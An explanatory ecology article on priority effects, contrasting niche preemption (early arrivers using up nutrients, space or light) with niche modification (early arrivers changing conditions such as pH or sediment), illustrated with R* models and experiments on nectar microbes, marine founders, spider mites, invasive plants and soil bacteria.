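# Niche preemption and niche modification: how early-arriving species keep latecomers out

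## Arrival order and its possible long-run outcomes

A priority effect occurs when how species affect one another depends on the order in which they arrive at a site. Early arrivers can reduce latecomers' chances, and sometimes keep them out altogether, in two main ways. In niche preemption, early arrivers reduce the resources that latecomers need, such as nutrients, space or light. In niche modification, they change the conditions at the site and so change which species can establish there.

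Biologists have described priority effects in very different organisms. Zou and Rudolf (2023), in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, compiled 268 empirical studies, 79 of them on land plants. Their other cases include shore invertebrates that settle first and physically block the rock surface, and reef fish that become more aggressive towards later arrivals. Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024), in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, reviewed the terms in use and found that they differ between fields. Palaeobiologists write of incumbency, immunologists of cross-protection and restoration ecologists of invasion resistance.

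### Community assembly

Community assembly is the process by which species from a wider region form a local community. After a fire, flood or plough clears a site, seeds, spores, larvae or adult animals reach it from the regional species pool, the set of species that could colonise it. Chance plays a large part in which species arrive first. Two fields with the same soil and climate may draw on the same pool but receive their colonists in a different order because the wind blew from a different direction in the week after ploughing.

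If arrival order made no difference, the two fields would come to resemble each other once all the species had arrived. Ecologists call the effect of order historical contingency, a broader term than "priority effect" because it also covers the order and timing of physical events such as storms and droughts.

A priority effect is inhibitory when the early arriver harms the latecomer's establishment, growth or reproduction, and facilitative when it helps them. Desert shrubs, for instance, cast shade in which drought-sensitive annual plants can grow. Early strains of a powdery mildew make it easier for later strains to infect the leaves of ribwort plantain. An early arriver that improves conditions usually also consumes resources, so it facilitates latecomers only if the benefit outweighs that loss. Stroud and colleagues note that nobody knows how common or strong facilitative effects are in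 nature. Most research has dealt with inhibition, of which the exclusion of latecomers is the extreme case.

### Microbes in a newly opened flower

The flowers of the sticky monkeyflower, a shrub of California and Oregon, open with sterile nectar, and hummingbirds then bring in bacteria and yeasts on their beaks and tongues. Individual birds carry different microbes, so the first colonist differs from flower to flower. That colonist can multiply quickly. Nectar yeasts reach 10,000 to 100,000 cells per microlitre within a few days, according to *Impact of Nectar Composition and Nectar Yeasts on Volatile Emissions*.

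Chappell, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor*, sampled 1,152 of these flowers, 96 at each of 12 sites along some 200 kilometres of Californian coast. Often either bacteria or yeasts dominated a flower. Both were rarely abundant in the same flower, and less often than they would have been if the two groups had spread independently.

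Arrival order could produce this pattern, but so could bacteria and yeasts living in different places or preferring different weather. Chappell and colleagues found no sign that plants farther apart differed more in their microbes, and temperature, rainfall and sampling date did not predict abundance. Flowers might also differ from the start in their nectar chemistry, with some suited to yeasts and others to bacteria. This is hard to rule out by surveying flowers that microbes have already colonised.

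An experiment can isolate the effect of arrival order because it starts every site in the same condition. Researchers filled sterile laboratory tubes with artificial nectar and added the most common nectar yeast, *Metschnikowia reukaufii*, and the most common nectar bacterium, *Acinetobacter nectaris*. They introduced the species in either order, two days apart, and measured growth after five days, roughly the lifespan of a flower. Each species grew worse when the other arrived first. The nectar was identical in every tube, so the difference had to come from arrival order. This is direct evidence of an inhibitory priority effect in both directions.

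### Requirement and impact

Ecologists use the concept of the niche to explain how an early arriver affects a latecomer. In their 2003 book *Ecological Niches*, Jonathan Chase and Mathew Leibold divided the niche into two parts. The requirement is the set of conditions a species needs for its births to at least balance its deaths. The impact is the species' effect on those conditions. A cactus and a fern have very different requirements. Two grasses may have nearly the same requirement but differ in impact if one takes up more nitrogen.

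A priority effect arises when the early arriver affects what the latecomer requires. The early arriver can use up a resource, as nectar yeasts do with amino acids, or alter a condition, as nectar bacteria do when they acidify the nectar.

An early arriver hinders a latecomer only if it changes the site substantially and the latecomer's requirements make it sensitive to those changes. The early arriver also needs time to change the site. A yeast cell that lands an hour before a bacterium has changed almost nothing by the time the bacterium arrives.

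### Growth from low numbers

A latecomer nearly always starts as a few individuals among many of an established species. Its prospects therefore depend on its per-head growth rate under those conditions, called its growth rate when rare. Suppose 10 cells of a newcomer enter nectar already filled by a resident. If there are 12 a day later, the newcomer's growth rate when rare is +0.2 per day. If there are 8, the rate is −0.2 per day and the newcomer is failing to invade.

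Ecologists build their test of coexistence on this quantity. Under the invasion criterion, which *The Invasion Criterion* reviews, stable coexistence requires every species in a community to increase when it is rare. For two species there are then three possibilities:

- Both species increase when rare, and they coexist.
- Only one of them increases when rare, and it wins whichever arrived first.
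- Neither increases when rare, and each can keep the other out. Ecologists call this mutual non-invasibility.

Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, measured these growth rates in four strains of nectar yeast. For every pair, in six kinds of artificial nectar, they let one strain grow for two days and then introduced the other. Of the 32 combinations they could analyse, 13 showed mutual non-invasibility and in 19 one strain could invade. The measurements were noisy, and only 6 of the 13 and 8 of the 19 were statistically clear. The strains nevertheless formed a consistent ranking, in which a weaker strain never invaded a stronger one. In some nectars, however, a weaker strain that arrived first could keep a stronger one out, so a species may hold a site that it could not have taken from an established competitor.

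The size of a species' mean growth rate when rare is less reliable than its sign. Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb point out in *Quantifying invasibility* that this rate can rise while the species' chance of becoming established falls. A few individuals can die out through bad luck even where average conditions favour them.

Mutual non-invasibility goes together with positive frequency dependence, in which a species grows better the larger its share of the community. At a site that always holds 1,000 individuals of two species, for example, a species with 100 individuals might fall to 82 in the next generation, while one with 900 might rise to 918. Under negative frequency dependence, a species does worse as its share grows, so 100 might rise to 118 and 900 might fall to 882. Buche (2022), in *Niche differences not fitness differences explain predicted coexistence*, includes the fixed total in the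 definition of frequency dependence, which separates the effect of a species' share from that of overall crowding.

Negative frequency dependence favours coexistence by protecting whichever species is rare, while positive frequency dependence works against the rare species, which is usually the latecomer. Both can occur in simple environments. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, a 2025 paper on a long-running evolution experiment with microbes, describes frequency dependence as the norm among closely related types competing for a single sugar, although it stresses the negative kind.

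### From fixed succession to alternative outcomes

Early plant ecology gave little weight to arrival order. In *Plant Succession* (1916), the American ecologist Frederic Clements compared vegetation to an organism that develops through fixed stages towards a final form determined by climate. Henry Gleason disagreed in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926), which treated the plant community as a product of the separate behaviour of its species. In a 1927 paper he argued that succession has no fixed course, but varies with the plants that happen to immigrate. The competition equations of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, from the same period, were compatible with this view because they allowed for cases in which the initially more abundant species wins. Montgomery Slatkin later used the term "priority effect" in a 1974 model of two competitors spread over many patches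 of habitat, the same year as John Sutherland's experiment on marine animals that settle on submerged tiles.

Communities can assemble by different routes. In his 2015 review *Historical contingency in community assembly*, the Stanford ecologist Tadashi Fukami distinguished three long-run outcomes.

Alternative stable states are different lasting communities that can form from the same potential colonists under the same conditions. A community in one of these states returns to it after a small disturbance, and only a heavy disturbance moves it to another. In the simplest case, neither of two species can invade once the other is established (mutual non-invasibility), so each forms a stable community on its own.

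Alternative transient states are differences between sites that arise from arrival history and last for generations but eventually disappear. All sites converge on the same community, by different routes and at different speeds. If a grass outgrows a herb by 1 percent per generation regardless of how common each is, and the herb arrived first at one site and holds 90 percent of the ground, the grass needs about 440 generations to reach 90 percent. For annual plants this is more than four centuries, even though there is no positive frequency dependence and only one possible end state.

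Interactions between the species can lengthen the delay further. Fukami and Nakajima (2013) simulated plant communities in which plants and soil affected each other in complex ways. The communities eventually converged, but differences between them persisted for a long time. The boundary between stable and transient states is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Systems tend to change slowly near the point at which a state becomes unstable, so alternative transient states can occur just outside the range of conditions that supports alternative stable states (DeMalach 2021).

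In compositional cycles, the community never settles. Species B replaces A, C replaces B, and A replaces C, as long as all three keep arriving from the species pool. Two sites can differ at any given time because their arrival histories have put them at different points in the same cycle.

### Why a priority effect does not reveal the outcome

An experiment in which the early arriver does better demonstrates a priority effect, but any of the three long-run outcomes could still follow. If the first-sown species still dominates a grassland plot after two summers, the plot may stay that way, may be slowly converging with its neighbours, or may be at one stage of a cycle.

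Most of the uncertainty comes from the length of the studies. Of the 257 studies whose duration Zou and Rudolf could determine in generations of the organisms concerned, 109 lasted one generation or less and 121 lasted more than five. The studies longer than five generations are mostly on microbes, plankton and other organisms that reproduce quickly, and only 11 of these followed communities of land plants. A study that ends before its plants or tadpoles have reproduced can show how early arrival changes survival or growth, but researchers can only infer the effects on the community over many generations, usually with a population model that uses numbers from the experiment.

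Early work required communities to remain different for longer than one complete turnover of individuals before anyone could conclude that they were in alternative states. Stroud and colleagues observe that experiments on long-lived organisms rarely meet this minimum standard. The standard is also weak, since the grass and herb above would remain different for hundreds of turnovers and still converge. More persuasive evidence comes from testing whether each species can increase from low numbers where the other is established, as Grainger and colleagues did with their yeasts.

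Yeast in a flower can double about ten times in five days, growing from 10 cells per microlitre to 10,000. Chappell and colleagues interpret the scarcity of mixed flowers as consistent with alternative stable states, and the experiment in tubes supports this interpretation. But they sampled each flower in the survey only once, and no flower lives long enough to show whether its community would have lasted.

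Many theorists use "priority effect" to mean alternative stable states, so by their definition two communities that converge after a thousand years never had one. Grainger and colleagues likewise reserve the term for mutual non-invasibility. This narrow definition makes the mathematics tractable but excludes much of what field ecologists observe. Fires, floods and grazing keep setting communities back to an earlier stage, and many are still in a transient state long after the last major disturbance, according to Stanford University's *Transient states*, a summary of Fukami's research. Under the broad definition, a difference that lasts forty years and then fades is still a priority effect, and showing that a difference is permanent requires separate evidence.

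## Niche preemption: excluding latecomers by using up resources

Niche preemption works through resources, meaning anything that one organism makes unavailable to another by using it, such as nitrate in soil, light, sugar in nectar or a patch of bare rock.

The process begins when a species reaches a site where resources are plentiful and multiplies. As its population grows, it consumes more in total, and the resource level falls. Growth slows, then stops when each individual takes in just enough to make up for deaths and other losses. A second species that arrives at this point has to live on the low level of resources that the first has left. If it cannot maintain itself at that level, its small population declines, even though it might have thrived at the same site a few weeks earlier.

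Preemption can inhibit a latecomer but never help it, because the early arriver's consumption leaves less of the resources that limit the latecomer's growth. If the two species use different resources, preemption has no effect. Delory, Weidlich and colleagues (2019), in *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late*, contrast this with niche modification, which can help latecomers as well as harm them.

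Legumes such as clover illustrate the boundary between niche preemption and niche modification. Bacteria in their roots fix nitrogen from the air, and if some of that nitrogen feeds a grass that arrives later, the clover has facilitated the grass by niche modification. Clover also takes less nitrogen from the soil than most plants do, because it gets much of its supply from the air, so a grass arriving among clover finds more soil nitrogen than it would among other grasses. This is still preemption, though a weaker form, because the grass would have found even more soil nitrogen on bare ground.

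### The resource level at which growth stops

Whether a latecomer can maintain itself depends on its R*, the resource level at which its growth balances its losses. David Tilman built a theory of competition on R* in 1982.

Let R be the resource level. A common formula for growth per head is rR/(K + R), where r is the maximum growth rate and K is the resource level at which growth reaches half that maximum. If losses per head are m, the net growth rate is rR/(K + R) − m. Setting this to zero gives

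rR = m(K + R), so R(r − m) = mK, and R* = mK/(r − m).

The formula applies when r is greater than m. Otherwise the species dies out at any resource level.

For example, two species might both have r = 1 and m = 0.5 per day. Species A has K = 2 and species B has K = 1, so B grows faster than A when the resource is scarce. R* is 0.5 × 2/0.5 = 2 for A and 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1 for B.

| Species | R* | Net growth at R = 10 | At R = 2 | At R = 1 |
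|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| B | 1 | +0.41 | +0.17 | 0 |

Both species grow well at an empty site where R is 10. If A arrives first, it draws the resource down to 2 and then stops increasing. It cannot hold the level lower, because below 2 its population would shrink and the resource would recover. B therefore finds the resource at 2 whether A has been there for a month or a decade, and increases by 0.17 per day. As B spreads, it pulls the level down towards 1, and A starves. If B arrives first, A finds the resource at 1, declines by 0.17 per day and fails to invade.

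B wins whichever species arrives first, although A's head start delays it. At +0.17 per day, B doubles about every four days, so it needs at least eight weeks to grow from 10 individuals to 100,000. Preempting a single nutrient slows the better competitor but does not exclude it permanently. Arrival order can decide the winner only when another factor is involved, such as competition for a second resource.

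Chance can also delay B's colonisation. A may temporarily grow beyond the numbers that the supply can support and push the resource below 2. If B's first few individuals arrive during such a dip, they may die out, and B cannot establish until more arrive.

R* depends on several traits, so a species with a high K does not always have the higher R*. If A lost only 0.3 per day, its R* would be 0.3 × 2/0.7, or about 0.86, and it would exclude B.

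### Pulsed supply and the early-bird effect

The calculation above assumes a steady supply, which lets the resource settle at a constant level. But many microbes, such as those in the gut, live on nutrients that come in pulses. Microbiologists imitate this with serial dilution, moving a small sample of a culture into fresh medium every day or two. After each transfer, the microbes grow until they use up nearly all the nutrients.

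Under these conditions, growth at high resource levels matters as well as R*. Suppose a third species, C, has r = 1.4, K = 5 and m = 0.5. Its R* is about 2.8, so B would exclude it under a steady supply. But just after a pulse raises the resource to 20, C grows at 0.62 per day and B at 0.45.

Lopez and Erez (2026), in *Mathematical Modelling and Intuition in Microbiology*, call one possible result of such a fast start the early-bird effect. A species that grows quickly at the beginning of a pulse becomes numerous enough to take most of the remaining nutrients, including those its competitors are better at using. Suppose two species begin with 100 cells each, and one doubles every hour while the other doubles every two hours. After six hours, the first has 6,400 cells and the second has 800. Even if each cell of the slower-growing species then takes up the remaining nutrient twice as fast,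 the faster-growing species gets four-fifths of it.

The effect strengthens as the pulses get larger, until all species are growing at close to their maximum rates. In some of Lopez and Erez's simulated communities, adding nutrients collapsed diversity and adding still more restored it. Erez, Lopez and colleagues, who introduced the effect in *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2019), also found a version with only one nutrient. Large pulses that don't saturate growth shift the community towards species that specialise in whichever nutrient is abundant at the start.

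Despite its name, the early-bird effect favours the species that grows faster on fresh nutrients, not the one that arrived first. Both species are present at the start of every nutrient pulse, and the advantage arises again with each pulse. A priority effect, by contrast, depends on the history of colonisation. In both cases one species uses up what another needs, so to tell the two effects apart, a researcher who finds a fast-growing species dominating a site has to know whether its competitors started at the same time.

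### Space on a submerged panel

Space is harder to share than nutrients, which continually return to soil and water, where every organism present can take up a share. A barnacle keeps its patch of rock until it dies or something dislodges or overgrows it. Species B could invade a site full of species A by living on the nutrient that A left over, but a larva cannot settle on rock that another animal already covers, however few resources it needs.

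Qi, DeMalach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* that space has its own version of R*, the share of patches that stay empty when a species has an area to itself. If individuals die at a rate of 0.1 per year, and each would colonise 0.5 new patches per year in an empty landscape, then 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, of the patches stay empty. A species that can persist with fewer empty patches may spread over many generations, but the current occupants delay it for as long as they live.

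Vieira, Flores and Dias (2018), in *Persistence and space preemption explain species‐specific founder effects*, tested preemption of space at a marina in south-eastern Brazil. They glued four young colonies of one of three animals to each of 72 plastic panels, measuring 15 by 20 centimetres, and hung the panels in the sea, where larvae of other species could settle on them. The bryozoan *Schizoporella errata*, which has a hard mineral skeleton, and the soft-bodied sea squirt *Botrylloides nigrum* both grow as flat sheets. The third founder, *Bugula neritina*, is a bryozoan that grows upright in branches and covers little surface. For comparison, the team left 12 panels without founders to natural settlement.

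After one month, *Schizoporella* founders covered about 40 percent of the surface. After five months, *Schizoporella* covered around 65 percent of the surface on panels it had founded, compared with 20 percent on panels founded by *Botrylloides* and 40 percent on those founded by *Bugula*. Over the whole experiment, panels founded by *Schizoporella* held fewer than seven kinds of organism on average, while the other founded panels held about ten.

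Counts of new settlers support the explanation that *Schizoporella* reduced settlement by taking up space. During the first month, fewer larvae settled on *Schizoporella* panels than on untouched ones, but the number per square centimetre of bare surface was about the same. The remaining gaps were as easy to colonise as gaps elsewhere, but there was less bare surface overall.

*Botrylloides* can also spread quickly over a flat surface, but it had no lasting effect on the community. About 80 percent of its founding colonies died within a month, probably in part because predators ate them, freeing the space they had held. An early arriver therefore has to survive as well as spread to preempt space.

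Vieira and colleagues varied the size of the founding colonies to represent shorter and longer head starts, and size made no difference to the result. Even the smaller colonies were 10 to 15 days old, so the experiment does not show how *Schizoporella* would fare with no head start. It also does not show that the dominance is permanent. Old colonies detach, and in studies from the 1970s *Schizoporella* died off and other species replaced it after about a year. Vieira and colleagues expect *Schizoporella* to dominate for longer at their site because its larvae settle there all year and can reclaim the gaps.

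### Light and the order of access

Light reaches the tallest leaves first, so a shorter plant receives only what passes through the canopy. The light it absorbs does not reduce the amount available to the plants above it.

Qi and colleagues modelled this kind of competition as a queue, in which the first species draws on the full supply and the second lives on what is left. They used a simpler formula in which growth increases linearly with the resource, so R* is m/(aw), where a is the rate at which an individual depletes the resource and w is the growth it gains from each unit. The outcome still depends on which species has the lower R*.

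Whether species A and B coexist depends on which gets the resource first. If A does, it leaves a level of 2. B needs only 1, so it can persist on what remains, and because it cannot reduce A's supply, the two coexist. Shade-tolerant herbs live below forest trees in this way. If B gets the resource first, it leaves a level of 1, which is too low for A, and A dies out. With equal access to the resource, B would exclude A.

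Qi and colleagues use "preemption" for a species' place in the queue, which in their model is a fixed trait, independent of arrival order. In a real meadow, a head start can determine which plant is taller. If the early arriver stayed taller, arrival order alone would decide whether A and B coexisted or B excluded A. But the early arriver is often overtaken, as when a tree seedling grows up through grass.

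### A weaker competitor that arrives first

Spider mites, tiny leaf-feeding relatives of spiders, also compete over the best place to feed. In *Order of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche preemption*, Fragata, Costa-Pereira and colleagues studied *Tetranychus evansi* and *Tetranychus urticae*, which both prefer the younger, more nutritious leaves of tomato plants. *T. evansi* usually displaces *T. urticae*. The team placed females of the two species on cut tomato leaves, either together or with one species 48 hours ahead, and counted the females on each leaf after two generations. They repeated each combination of arrival order and starting numbers in ten boxes.

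They then fitted a population model to the counts to predict the long-run outcome. When *T. evansi* arrived first or at the same time, the model predicted that it would exclude *T. urticae*. When the weaker *T. urticae* arrived first, the model predicted coexistence. In the boxes with that arrival order, fewer *T. evansi* females occupied one of the leaves they favoured when alone, which suggests that the early arrivers had pushed them onto poorer food. In the model, this preemption reduced the latecomer's advantage enough to keep *T. urticae* from being excluded, but it did not drive out *T. evansi*.

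Mites can also alter a plant's chemical defences, which would be niche modification. Fragata and colleagues found that both species suppressed the activity of defence genes in the plants they infested. If that suppression had mattered, each species should have produced more offspring when it arrived second, but neither did. The researchers concluded that niche modification was unlikely to explain the result.

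The coexistence is a prediction, since two generations are too few to observe it. The model used separate estimates of competition strength for each arrival order and applied them to all later generations, so it assumes that a 48-hour head start keeps affecting competition indefinitely. That would be doubtful on a growing plant, where new leaves keep appearing and either species can reach them first.

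### Similar species on the prairie

If early arrivers exclude latecomers by consuming resources, they should most strongly affect species that use the same resources at the same time. Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003), in *Community assembly and invasion*, tested this on prairie grassland. They sowed species from four functional guilds, groups of plants that live and use resources in similar ways, into 147 plots where earlier work had established and maintained plant communities of differing composition and diversity.

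Established plants most strongly inhibited newcomers from their own guild, and newcomers did worse in more diverse plots. Both results fit preemption, because a plot that already contains a guild has less of what that guild needs, and a plot with many species is likely to have fewer unused resources. Fargione and colleagues suggest in *Community assembly and invasion* that preemption could in theory explain many of the patterns in plant communities.

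The residents in this experiment were well established, so it resembles natural invasion more closely than most pot experiments do. But the sown species always arrived after the residents. The results therefore show that residents resist similar newcomers, but not whether the newcomers would have held the plots had they arrived first.

### South African ragwort in the greenhouse

Delory and colleagues tested both orders of arrival with *Senecio inaequidens*, or South African ragwort, which reached Europe with imported wool and has spread along railways and over other disturbed ground. In a greenhouse in Germany, they sowed it into large pots 21 days before, 21 days after or at the same time as a mixture of native grassland plants. The mixture was either three grasses or three grasses and three legumes, and each combination of sowing time and mixture had five pots. They cut and weighed all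 growth above the soil 60 days after the first sowing.

*Senecio* made up 96 percent of the above-ground biomass when it came first, 40 percent when all species started together and less than 0.6 percent when it came last. Native grasses that arrived late produced 77 to 93 percent less biomass than those that started at the same time as *Senecio*, and late native legumes produced 61 percent less.

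Late plants are also younger at harvest, which could make them smaller even without competition. Delory and colleagues dealt with this by sowing two sets of pots in which all the species started together, one at each sowing date. They could then compare late plants with others of the same age, using the index

P = (late − simultaneous)/(late + simultaneous),

where each term is the biomass of the species in that treatment. P runs from −1, when late plants produce nothing, through 0, when order makes no difference, to positive values when early arrivers help. If late plants weigh 4 grams and plants of the same age that started together with their competitors weigh 100 grams, P is −96/104, or −0.92. Late *Senecio* produced 96 to 99 percent less than plants of its own age, so its youth cannot account for the loss.

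Late *Senecio* plants also contained less nitrogen. The concentration in their shoots fell by 39 percent among grasses and by 24 percent where legumes were present, as expected if the early arrivers had taken up much of the soil nitrogen. Nitrogen isotope ratios in the shoots gave no sign that legumes had passed nitrogen to their neighbours. Delory and colleagues concluded that preemption probably played an important part, but their experiment did not separate the mechanisms, so it does not show how much of the effect came from lost nitrogen and how much from shade.

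### Nitrogen and toxins in *Chromolaena odorata*

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Growth and Competition of the Tropical Invader Chromolaena odorata*, also tested the effect of added nitrogen. The species, a shrubby plant from the Americas, forms dense stands across the tropics and produces chemicals that can harm other plants. In a garden in southern China, the team planted 36 seedlings in each of 90 one-metre plots. They planted *Chromolaena* 21 days before, at the same time as, or 21 days after seven native species, at three relative densities and with or without added nitrogen. They harvested the plants in October of the same year.

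*Chromolaena* that arrived late produced 75 to 88 percent less biomass than *Chromolaena* planted at the same time as the natives when no nitrogen was added, and 55 to 74 percent less when it was. Nitrogen also roughly tripled the late arrivals' share of total biomass. When *Chromolaena* arrived early, it generally grew no larger than when the species started together, but its share of the biomass rose in most treatments because the natives grew less.

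Wei and colleagues favour preemption over plant toxins as the explanation because late *Chromolaena* did worse where the natives had accumulated more biomass, had the lowest leaf nitrogen in unfertilised plots, and recovered part of its loss when nitrogen was added. Earlier research had also found that native seedlings could tolerate an extract of *Chromolaena* leaves.

The evidence on toxins is incomplete. The earlier tests covered six native species, while this experiment used seven. More importantly, those tests concern the harm that *Chromolaena* might do to natives, so they cannot explain why *Chromolaena* itself fared so badly when it came last. The natives might release chemicals that harm *Chromolaena*, but Wei and colleagues did not test this and say they cannot rule it out.

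The nitrogen evidence has gaps too. The team did not measure soil nitrogen, and in their overall analysis arrival order had no statistically clear effect on leaf nitrogen, although it did affect how green the leaves were. Fertiliser also helped *Chromolaena* in many of the plots where the plant had not arrived late. The best evidence that fertiliser reduced the disadvantage of arriving late is the change in *Chromolaena*'s share of the biomass. The combined effect of arrival order and nitrogen was statistically clear for that share, but not for height or total biomass.

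The plots in which all the species started together also had only one planting date, so late *Chromolaena* had three weeks less to grow than the plants it was compared with. Wei and colleagues argue that this mattered little because growth had slowed markedly by October. The *Senecio* experiment gives a cleaner measure of the disadvantage of arriving late because its controls were of equal age.

Adding nutrients does not necessarily help latecomers. Fragata and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kardol and colleagues in which preemption was strong where nutrients were plentiful, because the early plants grew quickly and took the space and light. Fertiliser that relieves a shortage of nitrogen can make a shortage of light worse.

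### What a single season leaves open

Both experiments measured plant growth, but neither followed the next generation. A latecomer that stays small may still invade. If a stunted plant sets 50 seeds and two of them survive to reproduce, the population is still doubling, so its growth rate when rare is positive. Delory and colleagues measured biomass but not seed production, and Wei and colleagues harvested the *Chromolaena* plants before they had finished growing.

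The other difficulty is that an experiment may end before B has had time to replace A. Suppose species A has filled a site with 100,000 individuals by the time 10 individuals of B arrive, and the experiment runs for another 39 days, as the *Senecio* experiment did after the second sowing. Even at its full rate of 0.17 per day, B would multiply only about 670-fold, to fewer than 7,000 individuals. A researcher who stopped there would find A still dominant, although B has the lower R* and would go on to replace it.

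## Niche modification: excluding latecomers by changing the conditions

An early arriver can also change features of a site that no organism uses up, such as the acidity of water or the firmness of mud. Ecologists call these features conditions rather than resources. After niche modification, a latecomer may fail even where food is plentiful. For example, if a resident bacterium has made its medium acidic and a newcomer cannot tolerate acid, adding sugar will not help the newcomer establish itself, and the resident may turn the sugar into more acid.

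Niche modification can reverse the R* ranking. In the earlier example of two species living on one nutrient, species B had an R* of 1 and species A an R* of 2, and B won whichever arrived first. Suppose A releases a waste product that is harmless to A but raises B's losses from 0.5 to 0.7 per day. Where A is established, B's R* becomes 0.7 × 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.3. A holds the resource at 2, so B declines. If B arrives first, there is no waste product, B draws the resource down to 1, and A declines. Whichever species arrives first now keeps the other out, even though B can still live on less of the resource than A when the waste is absent.

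### Ghost shrimp and bivalves

Ghost shrimp are crustaceans that burrow in the sand and mud of sheltered shores. As they dig, they throw sediment onto the surface, where it can smother small animals. One burrow can produce nearly 30 millilitres of sediment a day. At that rate, 100 burrows in a square metre would cover that area with about 3 millimetres of sediment a day.

The marine ecologist Charles Peterson used ghost shrimp as an example in a 1984 paper on how to recognise alternative stable states. The shrimp alter the sediment in ways that affect bivalves such as clams, so neighbouring patches of one lagoon may differ in both sediment and animals. Under a strict rule of the time, ecologists could claim alternative stable states only where both sites had the same physical conditions, since otherwise the conditions might explain the difference. Peterson objected that different conditions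 do not rule out alternative states if the organisms caused the difference. His point has won acceptance, according to Knowlton (2004). The strict rule would have prevented niche modification from ever counting as a cause of alternative stable states, because a modified site always differs physically from an unmodified one.

Researchers still have to show that the animals caused the difference. Berkenbusch (2000) compared parts of a tidal sandflat where the ghost shrimp *Callianassa filholi* was naturally dense with parts where it was sparse. The dense areas held fewer species and fewer individuals, including fewer of the small bivalve *Perrierina turneri*. This fits Peterson's account, but a survey of natural densities cannot rule out that the shrimp settled where the sediment already suited them and not the bivalves.

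### Ecosystem engineering and niche construction

Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak introduced the term "ecosystem engineer" in 1994 for organisms that physically change materials and so control what resources other species can get. Allogenic engineers change materials around them, as ghost shrimp do by digging and beavers do by felling trees. Autogenic engineers change a site with their own bodies, as corals do by building reefs. The term covers physical niche modification, so many ecologists would not apply it to a bacterium that changes nectar chemically by acidifying it.

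Eelgrass, a flowering plant of shallow seabeds, is an autogenic engineer whose roots and underground stems form a mat in the sediment. Castorani et al. (2014) placed structural mimics of these roots and stems in plots where ghost shrimp lived, and the shrimp disappeared. The mimics took up no nutrients, so physical structure alone was enough to displace the shrimp. Castorani et al. attribute the effect to habitat modification. But roots also occupy space where shrimp could burrow, and space is a resource, so the experiment does not fully separate modification from preemption.

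Modification does not always make arrival order decisive. Castorani et al. describe eelgrass as the superior competitor. The shrimp persist by quickly colonising gaps that disturbance opens at the edges of eelgrass patches. Shrimp that reach a gap first can hold it for a while, as a weaker competitor can under preemption. For arrival order to determine the outcome permanently, the shrimp would also have to keep eelgrass out of the ground they hold. Burrowing shrimp have excluded eelgrass from some tidal flats, but that does not show that either species could hold the same site by arriving first.

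"Niche construction" is a broader term from evolutionary biology, and biologists disagree about how much it should cover. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, who did most to promote the term, apply it to any activity by which organisms change their own or each other's niches, including using up a resource. Richard Dawkins argued in 2004 that "construction" should refer only to changes that evolved because they benefit the builder, such as a beaver's dam, and that mere by-products should be called "niche changing".

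Microbiologists use the term "niche construction" both broadly and narrowly. In *Spatial structure*, Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026) define it as modifying the immediate environment so that niche conditions change. Their example is a biofilm, a layer of cells embedded in slime, that shields oxygen-sensitive bacteria from oxygen. By contrast, *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* uses the term as the heading for results it explains largely by glucose depletion.

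The broad meaning of niche construction, which includes consuming resources, is impractical for studying priority effects. It makes every case of preemption a case of niche construction as well, so the term cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. "Niche modification" avoids this problem because it excludes consumption. The broad meaning still has some justification, since a bacterium that ferments sugar consumes a resource and releases acid in the same reaction, and both changes affect which organisms do well afterwards.

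### Changes that favour the modifier

An early-arriving species strengthens its hold on a site if it changes conditions there in ways that favor it over its competitors. As it becomes more common, it changes the conditions further, which makes it more common still.

In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, Ratzke and Gore (2018) studied this feedback in bacteria that change the acidity of their surroundings. They isolated 119 strains from a roughly one-milligram grain of soil and grew them in a medium containing glucose and urea. Nearly all the strains changed the medium's pH. Bacteria can lower pH by turning glucose into organic acids and raise it by splitting urea into ammonia.

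Ratzke and Gore tested competition using four species from a strain library. Two of them were *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which produces lactic acid and grows best in acidic conditions, and *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, which produces ammonia and grows best in alkaline conditions. Ratzke and Gore mixed these two in eight proportions, from 1 to 99 percent, at starting pH values between 6 and 7, and moved one-hundredth of each culture into fresh medium every day. The species that was more abundant at the start drove the other extinct.

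Their mathematical model explains why. In simplified form, a species' growth per head is

(1 − n/K)(f(p) − δ),

where n is its density, K is the maximum density and p is the concentration of protons, which is higher in more acid water. The function f(p) peaks at 1 at the acidity the species prefers and falls off on either side, and δ is the maximum death rate. With δ set to 0.5, the species grows where f(p) is above 0.5 and declines where it is below. The bacteria in turn change p at a rate that depends on their numbers. If each unit of the acid-producing species pushes p up by 0.1 and each unit of the ammonia-producing species pushes it down by 0.1, a mixture of 0.9 units of the former and 0.1 of the latter has a net push of 0.09 − 0.01 = +0.08. The medium turns acid, the minority dies back, and the push becomes stronger. Reversing the proportions reverses the outcome.

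When Ratzke and Gore left out the glucose and urea, the pH no longer shifted and the two species coexisted. This supports the idea that acidity caused the exclusion. But glucose and urea are also nutrients, so removing them also changed how the species competed for resources. A better test would have kept the nutrients and added a buffer, a substance that resists changes in pH, as the researchers did with other pairs of species.

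The daily transfers replaced 99 percent of the medium, so the winning species had to make most of its acid or ammonia again each day. Its advantage carried over mainly through its greater numbers. Both species entered the tubes together, and the experiment varied their starting proportions rather than their arrival times. A head start would give the early arriver the same advantage by letting it become the majority before its competitor appears.

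A small population can fail even without a competitor. Starting at pH 6, *C. ammoniagenes* on its own survived daily dilution only above a minimum density, because a sparse population could not raise the pH enough. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Adding more buffer raised the minimum density. The effect hinders latecomers, which usually arrive in small numbers at a site where the resident counteracts the changes they make. It can also prevent a species from establishing first if too few individuals land on an empty but unsuitable site.

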